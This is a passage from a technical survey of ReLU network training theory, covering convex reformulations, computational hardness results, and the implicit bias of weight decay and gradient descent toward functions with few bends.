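where Fₖ is the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)·xₖ over all patterns Sᵢ that contain k, and all pᵢ and qᵢ lie in Kᵢ. This problem is convex. To get back to a network, we turn each nonzero pᵢ into a neuron with input weights pᵢ/√‖pᵢ‖ and output weight √‖pᵢ‖, and do the same for qᵢ with a negative output weight.

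A solution could have as many as 2P nonzero vectors, but there is always one with at most m. Each vector produces a list of m outputs, one for each data point. If there are more than m nonzero vectors, some weighted sum of their lists is zero, with weights that are not all zero. We can then lengthen some vectors and shorten others without changing the network's outputs. The penalty changes at a constant rate as we do this, and at a minimum that rate must be zero. So we can continue until one vector disappears, and repeat until at most m remain. The smallest number of nonzero vectors in any solution, N*, is therefore at most m, and the convex problem and the original one have the same minimum whenever the width is at least N*.

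The number of patterns P is at most the number of sectors per neuron counted earlier, which grows like mⁿ for a fixed number n of inputs. With the 9,902 patterns for 100 points in the plane, the convex problem has 59,412 unknowns and about 2 million inequalities. This is large but solvable, unlike the 10²¹ problems above. The running time grows like (m/r)³ʳ, where r is now the rank of the data matrix, at most n + 1 for n inputs and a bias, so it is polynomial in m for a fixed number of inputs but exponential in the rank. For data of high rank, Pilanci and Ergen suggest using a random sample of the patterns. The dual problem gives a lower bound on the minimum loss, and a trained network's loss exceeds the minimum by at most the gap between its loss and this bound.

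In one experiment, stochastic gradient descent fitted networks to five data points on a line, from ten random starts for each width. With eight neurons, runs got stuck above the convex problem's minimum. More runs reached that minimum with 15 neurons, and still more with 50.

In the earlier example with data points (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the solution for λ < 1 is (1 − λ)|x|, with one positive neuron on at x = 1 and another on at x = −1, each of length 1 − λ. In the original problem, training could get stuck with both neurons on at x = 1 and none on at x = −1. The convex problem always includes a vector for the missing pattern, so training can lower the loss by lengthening that vector from zero.

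### The set of best weights

*Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) describes all the solutions of this convex problem. For a strictly convex loss such as the squared loss, every solution gives the same outputs at the data points. The vector for a given pattern and sign also has the same direction in every solution where it is nonzero. If two solutions had different directions for it, their average would have the same fit and a smaller penalty. Only the lengths can vary, and they must be nonnegative and satisfy linear equations. The solutions therefore form a polytope, as Mishkin and Pilanci had found earlier.

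A network of width N can represent only solutions with at most N neurons, so its set of best weights can split into separate parts. M* denotes the largest width at which this set still has an isolated point.

| Width | Set of best weights |
|---|---|
| N* | finitely many isolated points |
| N* + 1 or more | at least one connected part with more than one point |
| M* | at least one isolated point |
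| M* + 1 or more | no isolated points |
| the smaller of N* + M* and m + 1, or more | a single connected set |

For the two data points above, the network needs two neurons, one for each side. A network of width 2 has exactly two best settings, which differ only in the order of the neurons. With width 3, we can gradually transfer one neuron's contribution to the spare neuron without changing the function or the penalty. Repeating this lets us swap the two original neurons, so all the best settings are connected.

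Kim and colleagues also prove that at the Clarke stationary points of the original problem, the input weights can point in only finitely many directions, which depend on the data. Gradient methods may stop at some of these points.

### One neuron, or two inputs

If a single neuron σ(w·x + b) can fit the data perfectly, its weights are easy to find with a linear program, which requires w·x + b = y at points with positive targets and w·x + b ≤ 0 at points with target 0. If no perfect fit exists, finding the best fit requires deciding at which points the neuron should be on. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, credit Dey and colleagues and Goel and colleagues with proofs that finding the best fit is NP-hard when the input dimension can grow. With two or more neurons, even deciding whether a perfect fit exists is NP-hard.

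Froese and Hertrich proved that the problem stays NP-hard with only two inputs if the number of neurons can grow. So unless P = NP, no algorithm runs in time polynomial in both the number of data points and the number of neurons, even when the number of inputs is fixed. Arora and colleagues had left open whether such an algorithm exists.

The proof uses walls with flat tops, which the paper calls levees. With t = x₂ − sx₁, a levee is

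σ(t + 2) − σ(t + 1) − σ(t − 1) + σ(t − 2).

A levee is a function that equals 1 on a stripe through the origin and 0 further out, and it takes four neurons to build. Data points on three parallel lines force any perfect fit with four bends to be a levee. Extra points with target 0 rule out all but a few chosen slopes s, so the levee's direction encodes one choice from a few options. The full data set combines shifted copies of this arrangement, and a perfect fit to it exists exactly when a given logical formula has a solution.

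Approximating the lowest loss to within a constant factor does not make the problem easier, because the question is whether the loss can be exactly 0. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the lowest loss would still have to return a loss of 0 whenever a perfect fit exists. Froese and Hertrich leave open whether the problem is also hard when we allow a fixed additional error.

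When the number of neurons is fixed at four and the number of inputs can grow, finding a perfect fit is W[1]-hard. This means that the power of m in the running time almost certainly has to grow with the number of inputs.

### Why a second output makes training harder

With a single output, enumerating activation patterns works because rescaling can turn each neuron's output weight into +1 or −1. A neuron that feeds two outputs has two outgoing weights, and rescaling cannot do this for both. Their ratio is still unknown and multiplies the input weights, so the problem for a fixed pattern is no longer convex.

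Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2023), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, show that shared neurons are the only obstacle to this method. If each hidden neuron feeds at most one other neuron, they can find the best weights in polynomial time for any fixed architecture, even with several hidden layers and outputs. In such a network, we can move the size of every later weight back to the first layer. They also show how to turn any fixed architecture into one of this kind with the same depth that can compute at least as much. One way is to give each neuron its own copy of the neurons that feed it. They describe the complexity of training fixed architectures with shared neurons as an open question.

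If the number of neurons can grow and the outputs share hidden neurons, training is ∃ℝ-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* for networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. This makes training harder than NP-complete problems if NP ≠ ∃ℝ, as is commonly assumed.

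If a logical formula has a solution, we can write the solution down and check it quickly. NP is the class of problems with this property. The solutions of polynomial equations may be irrational or need an enormous number of digits, so the same method does not work for them. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, explain that ∃ℝ contains NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers think ∃ℝ is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

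Bertschinger and colleagues represent each unknown number as the slope of a piece of the function, and each piece extends along a stripe in the plane. Where stripes cross, their contributions add up, so a data point there can enforce an equation such as X + Y = Z. A single output can enforce only linear equations. Two outputs share the positions of their bends, and a stripe with five bends can link a slope X in one output to a slope Y in the other so that XY = 1. Together, sums and inverses can express any system of polynomial equations.

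As a result, some data sets with rational coordinates can be fit perfectly only if some weights are irrational. For √2, or any other root of a polynomial with integer coefficients, there is a data set that a network of the given width can fit perfectly only by using that number. If the network has one output, this cannot happen, and the problem is in NP.

### Weights with finitely many digits

Computers store weights with limited precision, so allowing exact real numbers may exaggerate the difficulty. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) requires the weights to be fractions whose length in bits is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. With this restriction, training ReLU networks of any depth is NP-complete. It is still hard, but no harder than other NP-complete problems, because we can check any proposed weights quickly by running the network.

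This check is fast because a ReLU layer only multiplies, adds and sets negative numbers to zero. Each layer lengthens the numbers by roughly as many digits as its weights have. If the activation function were x² instead, each layer would roughly double the number of digits. Starting from 3, ten layers of squaring give a number with 489 digits. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that for deep networks with such polynomial activations, training is #P-hard for a specially designed loss, and even computing a chosen bit of the gradient is #P-hard.

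### Finding the smallest network

We can also fix the target function and ask for the smallest network that approximates it. In *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Lee (2026) studies targets that are themselves ReLU networks, where the error must stay within a given tolerance over the whole input space. Lee proves that finding the smallest number of neurons in a two-hidden-layer approximation is NP-hard for every fixed number of inputs and outputs, even one input and one output.

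The proof turns a logical formula into a target function. If the formula has no solution, the constant function 0 approximates the target within the tolerance, so no hidden neurons are needed. If it has a solution, the approximation needs at least n + 2 neurons for n inputs. With one input, that is three neurons, just enough to build a bump such as σ(2 − σ(x)) − 2σ(1 − σ(x)).

The hard part is therefore deciding whether the target is small enough to replace with 0. The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every target, but we learn little from it about how hard it is to choose between two reasonable architectures whose errors we already know.

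### Why training can succeed anyway

The hard data sets have a perfect fit only if a puzzle has a solution, and the network has barely enough neurons for that fit. With at least as many neurons as data points, a perfect fit always exists and is easy to construct. We choose a direction a in which the numbers a·xᵢ are all different, sort the points by these numbers, and place the bend of one neuron σ(a·x − t) just before each point. Each neuron affects only its own point and later ones, so we can set the output weights one at a time, in order. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (Boob, Dey and Lan, 2018) likewise gives both an NP-hardness proof and, for networks whose first layer is wide enough, a polynomial-time algorithm.

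The convex reformulation is consistent with Froese and Hertrich's hardness result for two inputs. Their result concerns networks with fewer neurons than data points, whereas the reformulation may need as many neurons as data points.

In practice, training also has an easier goal than the one in the theorems, because a low loss is enough. When Pilanci and Ergen trained networks with 50 neurons on 50 points in the plane, most runs of stochastic gradient descent ended slightly above the global minimum. Safran and Shamir found similar results in experiments with 20 teacher neurons.

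The theorems imply that, unless P = NP, there are data sets on which gradient descent must either stop at weights that are not the best or take extremely long. Excluding steep functions would not remove all of these cases, because whenever one of Bertschinger and colleagues' data sets has a perfect fit, it also has one with small slopes. Bertschinger and colleagues note that gradient descent has no general guarantee of success, although it can sometimes be proved to succeed under additional assumptions about the problem.

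## Which functions that fit the data do weight decay and gradient descent favour?

In networks with one input and one hidden layer, weight decay favours functions whose slope changes as little as possible in total. If the penalty includes the biases, it often also selects the function with the fewest bends. Gradient descent from small initial weights tends to line up many neurons in a few directions, so a very wide network can end up computing a function that a narrow one could. Much less is known about deeper networks.

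### From weights to slope changes

A neuron vσ(wx + b) with one input changes the slope of the function by v|w| at its breakpoint. If we leave its bias out of the penalty, the neuron adds (v² + w²)/2 to the penalty. As in the convex reformulation, rescaling the neuron can lower this to a minimum of |vw|, which is the size of its slope change. Adding these minimums over all the neurons gives the total size of the function's slope changes, as long as neurons with the same breakpoint don't change the slope in opposite directions.

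The function 1 − |x − 1| passes through the data points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Its slope changes once, from 1 to −1, so its penalty is 2. A function that equals this one between x = 0 and x = 2 and is zero elsewhere also fits, but its slope goes from 0 to 1 to −1 to 0, so its penalty is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Any function that fits must have a slope of at least 1 somewhere between the first two points and at most −1 somewhere between the last two, so its penalty is at least 2.

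At any fixed strength λ, weight decay also keeps the function from fitting the data exactly. Suppose we minimise half the sum of squared errors plus λ times the weight decay penalty. For λ < 1/3, the best outputs at the three points are λ, 1 − 2λ and λ, and the slope changes by only 2 − 6λ. For larger λ, the best function is the constant 1/3.

As λ tends to zero, the function approaches the exact fit, whose weight penalty before scaling by λ is 2. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves a general version for networks with one hidden layer of fixed width, with biases included in the penalty. As the penalty vanishes, the optimal weights stay bounded, and any limit point has the smallest norm among the weights that minimise the unpenalised loss. If the network can fit the data exactly, very weak weight decay therefore leads to minimum-norm interpolation, which means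 choosing the function that passes through all the data points with the smallest weights.

### The exact cost with one input

Savarese, Evron and colleagues calculated the smallest possible cost of any function of one input in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019). They allow any number of neurons in one hidden layer and leave all biases unpenalised. The cost of f is the larger of two numbers:

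- the total slope change, which for a smooth function is the integral of |f″(x)|;
- |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|, where f′(−∞) and f′(+∞) are the slopes at the far left and far right.

The second number is needed because each hinge faces left or right. A right-facing hinge adds its slope change to f′(+∞), and a left-facing one subtracts its own from f′(−∞), so the sum of the two end slopes cannot exceed the total penalty on the hinges. The straight line f(x) = x has no bends, but its end slopes add up to 2, so a network that computes it must have a penalty of at least 2, which is the penalty of σ(x) − σ(−x).

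The hinge σ(x) therefore fits the two data points (0, 0) and (1, 1) with a weight-decay penalty of 1, which is lower than the straight line's. The hinge 1 − σ(1 − x) also fits them with a penalty of 1, so the fit with the smallest penalty is not unique.

Many papers avoid this by adding an unpenalised skip connection ax + b to the network. The penalty is then just the total slope change, which is zero for straight lines.

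### When several functions tie

Savarese and colleagues proved that joining neighbouring data points with straight lines, and choosing suitable slopes at the two ends, always gives a fit with the smallest possible weight-decay penalty, though many other fits can have the same penalty. For the data points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 0), the straight-line fit min{x, 1, 3 − x} has slopes 1, 0 and −1, so it has two bends of size 1. The function min{x, 3 − x} also fits the data, with a single bend of size 2. Both have a penalty of 2, as does any function that follows the same outer lines and whose slope falls gradually from 1 to −1 between x = 1 and x = 2.

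Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, describes all the cheapest fits for networks with a free skip connection. Outside the data, and in the first and last gaps between data points, the function follows the line that joins the dots. In every other gap, we compare how that line bends at the two neighbouring data points:

- If it bends in opposite directions, or does not bend at one of them, the function is straight in the gap.
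- If it bends upwards at both, the function can be any convex curve that lies on or below the line and fits together with its neighbours. It also has to stay above the straight continuations of the line from either side.
- If it bends downwards at both, the same holds upside down.

A minimum-norm fit is therefore never steeper than the steepest line between neighbouring data points. Suppose the data come from a function whose slope never exceeds L in absolute value, sampled at the m evenly spaced inputs 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. Every input between 0 and 1 is within 1/m of a data point, and over that distance the function and the fit can each change by at most L/m. The error of every minimum-norm fit is therefore at most 2L/m, and Hanin notes that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

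When several functions tie for the lowest cost, the one we get depends on the training run. Savarese and colleagues trained two networks, one with 20 neurons and one with 100, on the same ten points with very weak weight decay. Both reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but computed different functions.

### Charging for the biases

Adding the biases to the penalty breaks the ties. The smallest cost of a neuron is then |v|√(w² + b²). If it bends at x = t, then b = −wt, so the cost is

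|vw|√(1 + t²).

In *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (2023), Boursier and Flammarion prove that, with an unpenalised skip connection, the smallest norm penalty needed to represent a function is the sum of its absolute slope changes, each multiplied by √(1 + t²), where t is the position of the change.

For the four data points above, the single bend at x = 3/2 now has a penalty of 2√3.25 ≈ 3.61, and the two bends at x = 1 and x = 2 have a total penalty of √2 + √5 ≈ 3.65. The single bend has the smaller penalty because √(1 + t²) is strictly convex in t. If two bends go in the same direction and no data point lies strictly between them, we can replace them with one bend at their weighted average position. This lowers the penalty and changes the function only between the two old positions, so the function still fits the data.

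Boursier and Flammarion prove that the fit with the smallest weight decay penalty is always unique. It also has the fewest possible bends, provided that the line joining the data points never bends in the same direction at four or more points in a row. They give an example with six data points where this condition fails and the fit has more bends than necessary. For classification, where the function only has to be at least 1 at points labelled 1 and at most −1 at points labelled −1, every solution with the smallest penalty has the fewest possible bends, whatever the data.

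A drawback of this penalty is that it depends on where we place the origin. It is smaller for bends near x = 0, so shifting all the data sideways can change the shape of the best function.

Boursier and Flammarion trained a network with 200 neurons and no skip connection. When they penalised the biases, the learned function had two bends, the fewest that can fit the data. Without this penalty, the bends were scattered and the function looked almost smooth in places. When training started from small weights, however, the function had few bends whether or not the biases were penalised, which suggests that gradient descent itself helps produce functions with few bends.

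### Several inputs

With several inputs, a neuron whose bias is not penalised adds at least |v|‖w‖ to the penalty, which is the size of its bend along a whole hyperplane. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) extends the penalty to general functions using the Radon transform, which records a function's integral over every hyperplane. For n inputs, the formula involves n + 1 derivatives of these integrals, so a finite penalty requires more smoothness as n grows. Shrinking a bump to a tenth of its radius while keeping its height multiplies its penalty by ten. A pyramid on a flat plain has an infinite penalty, although a network with two hidden layers can compute it with finite weights. For m data points that determine an affine function uniquely, Parhi and Nowak (2020) prove in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks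 and Ridge Splines* that some solution with the smallest penalty consists of an affine function and at most m − n − 1 neurons. As with one input, other solutions with the same penalty may have more neurons.

### How neurons line up

Boursier and Flammarion cite a proof by Chistikov and colleagues that, in some regression problems, gradient descent ends at a function with the fewest bends even though another fit has smaller weights. Gradient descent can also favour simple functions without any weight decay.

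Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) gave an early explanation in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*. They trained a network with 200 hidden neurons on five points at x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 with targets 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The final function wiggled between the points when the initial weights were large, but usually joined neighbouring points with straight lines when they were small. The breakpoints gathered in a few places while the loss hardly changed, and then the loss fell.

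To see why, consider gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors. When all the weights are tiny, the output is close to 0, so the error at each data point depends only on its target. The neurons therefore don't yet influence one another. A neuron's weight and bias (w, b) move in the direction vD, where

D = the sum of yₖ(xₖ, 1) over the data points where the neuron is on.

D is constant within a sector, where the neuron is on at a fixed set of data points. Neurons turn towards D if v is positive and away from it if v is negative. Some cross into another sector, where D is different. Many neurons end up pointing in one of a few directions, and those with the longest D grow fastest.

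For the data points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), only the middle point has a nonzero target, so D = (1, 1) for every neuron that is on at x = 1. Those with positive v all turn towards σ(x + 1), whose breakpoint at x = −1 lies outside the data. They are then on at all three points, so they can only fit a straight line, and they settle at the constant 1/3. This leaves errors at all three points, so neurons that are still tiny and are on only at x = 0 or only at x = 2 can then grow with negative output weights and bend the function down at both ends.

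Maennel and colleagues prove that, as the initial weights shrink to zero, the final function approaches one of finitely many functions that depend on the data but not on the width. For K data points on a line, these functions have at most 2K + 1 bends. This limit does not always describe real training, because it can leave too few directions to fit the data. For example, if all the targets are positive, only one direction may remain. Maennel and colleagues therefore also study a model that adds tiny neurons one at a time, as in the second stage of the three-point example.

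### Effective width collapse

In July 2026, *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* showed that neurons can also gather in finitely many directions even when the initial weights are not small. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and any input dimension, trained on any finite data set without repeated inputs. It assumes weight decay on all weights and biases, and a little random noise in every training step.

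The theorem applies in a sequence of limits. First, the width grows to infinity while the training steps shrink, so that the other neurons affect each neuron only through the whole network's errors. Training then runs until the distribution of neurons settles, and finally the noise tends to zero. The proof uses smooth, bounded approximations of ReLU and removes them at the end.

At low noise, neurons gather where their own contribution to the penalised loss is lowest. Write z = (w, b), and let eⱼ be the network's error at the data point xⱼ, divided by the number of data points. A neuron with output weight v contributes

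v · (sum of eⱼ(w·xⱼ + b) over the points where it is on) + (λ/2)(v² + ‖z‖²).

The data divide the space of z into the sectors described earlier. Within one sector, the sum is linear in z, so we can write it as λP·z for a fixed vector P. The best output weight is v = −P·z, which leaves

(λ/2)(‖z‖² − (P·z)²).

Neurons shrink towards zero in directions where this expression is positive. If it were negative, they would grow and change the errors. Once training has settled, neurons of nonzero size can therefore remain only in directions where the expression is zero. No such direction exists in the sector where a neuron is off at every data point, because P = 0 there.

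The full proof shows that the number of remaining directions is at most one less than the number of sectors. This bound is 2m − 1 for m points on a line and 73 for nine points in general position in the plane. No two remaining directions have the same pattern of data points where the neuron is on, off or exactly at its boundary. Neurons that share a direction act as one neuron, so the infinitely wide network computes the same function as a network with at most this many neurons.

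In the main experiment, 1,000 neurons trained on nine data points in the plane for two million steps, with weight decay but no added Gaussian noise. The neurons that did not shrink almost to zero formed a few clusters, each less than 0.05 degrees across.

The bends can lie away from the data points. For two data points at x = −c and x = c with the same target, the final function is a straight line if c < 1 and can bend only at x = ±1/c if c ≥ 1. This is because the best direction for a neuron that is on only at x = c is (c, 1), as in early alignment, and σ(cx + 1) bends at x = −1/c.

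The theorem on directions assumes that the distributions of neurons converge in a suitable sense, and nobody has proved that they always do. It also gives no width at which a finite network starts to behave like the infinite one. The theorem extends *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks* (Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli, 2021), which studied networks with one input and found at most three bends between neighbouring data points.

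### Deeper networks

The formulas for slope changes, the results on the fewest bends and the collapse theorem all concern one hidden layer. In deeper networks, weight decay no longer adds up the sizes of the bends. Consider a chain with one neuron in each of k hidden layers, whose k + 1 weights multiply to c. Making all the weights equal in size gives the lowest cost,

((k + 1)/2) · |c|^(2/(k+1)).

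For one hidden layer, the weight decay penalty is |c|, so doubling the function doubles the penalty. For two hidden layers, it is 1.5|c|^(2/3), so doubling the function raises the penalty by only 59%, and one large component has a smaller penalty than two separate ones of half the size.

Depth can also reduce the weight decay penalty for rapidly oscillating functions. On the interval from 0 to 1, the sawtooth made of ten composed tents has 1,023 breakpoints, and its slope changes by 2,048 at each. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared weights, excluding biases, then representing this sawtooth with one hidden layer incurs a penalty of at least 2,095,104. The ten-layer network with three neurons per layer has a penalty of 337.5 before any rescaling of its weights.

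*Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) studies the smallest weight-decay penalty with which networks of any depth can represent a function. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses a different measure of a function's size, under which depth alone does not make highly oscillating functions small. A preference for functions with few oscillations therefore depends on the penalty as well as the architecture.

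*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) analyses how gradient descent, started from small weights, leaves the saddle point at the origin, where all weights are zero. Along the best escape direction, the weight matrix of layer ℓ stretches one direction at least ℓ^(1/4) times as much as any perpendicular one, so the factor is at least 2 in layer 16. Deeper layers are closer to rank one and initially pass on little more than a single combination of their inputs. Bantzis and colleagues suggest that training then moves from saddle to saddle as this rank increases, but their theorem covers only the first escape. Maennel and colleagues had already seen deep networks join the data points with straight lines in their five-point experiment, but *Compressive Sensing* (2026) still calls the extension of early alignment beyond one hidden layer "widely open".
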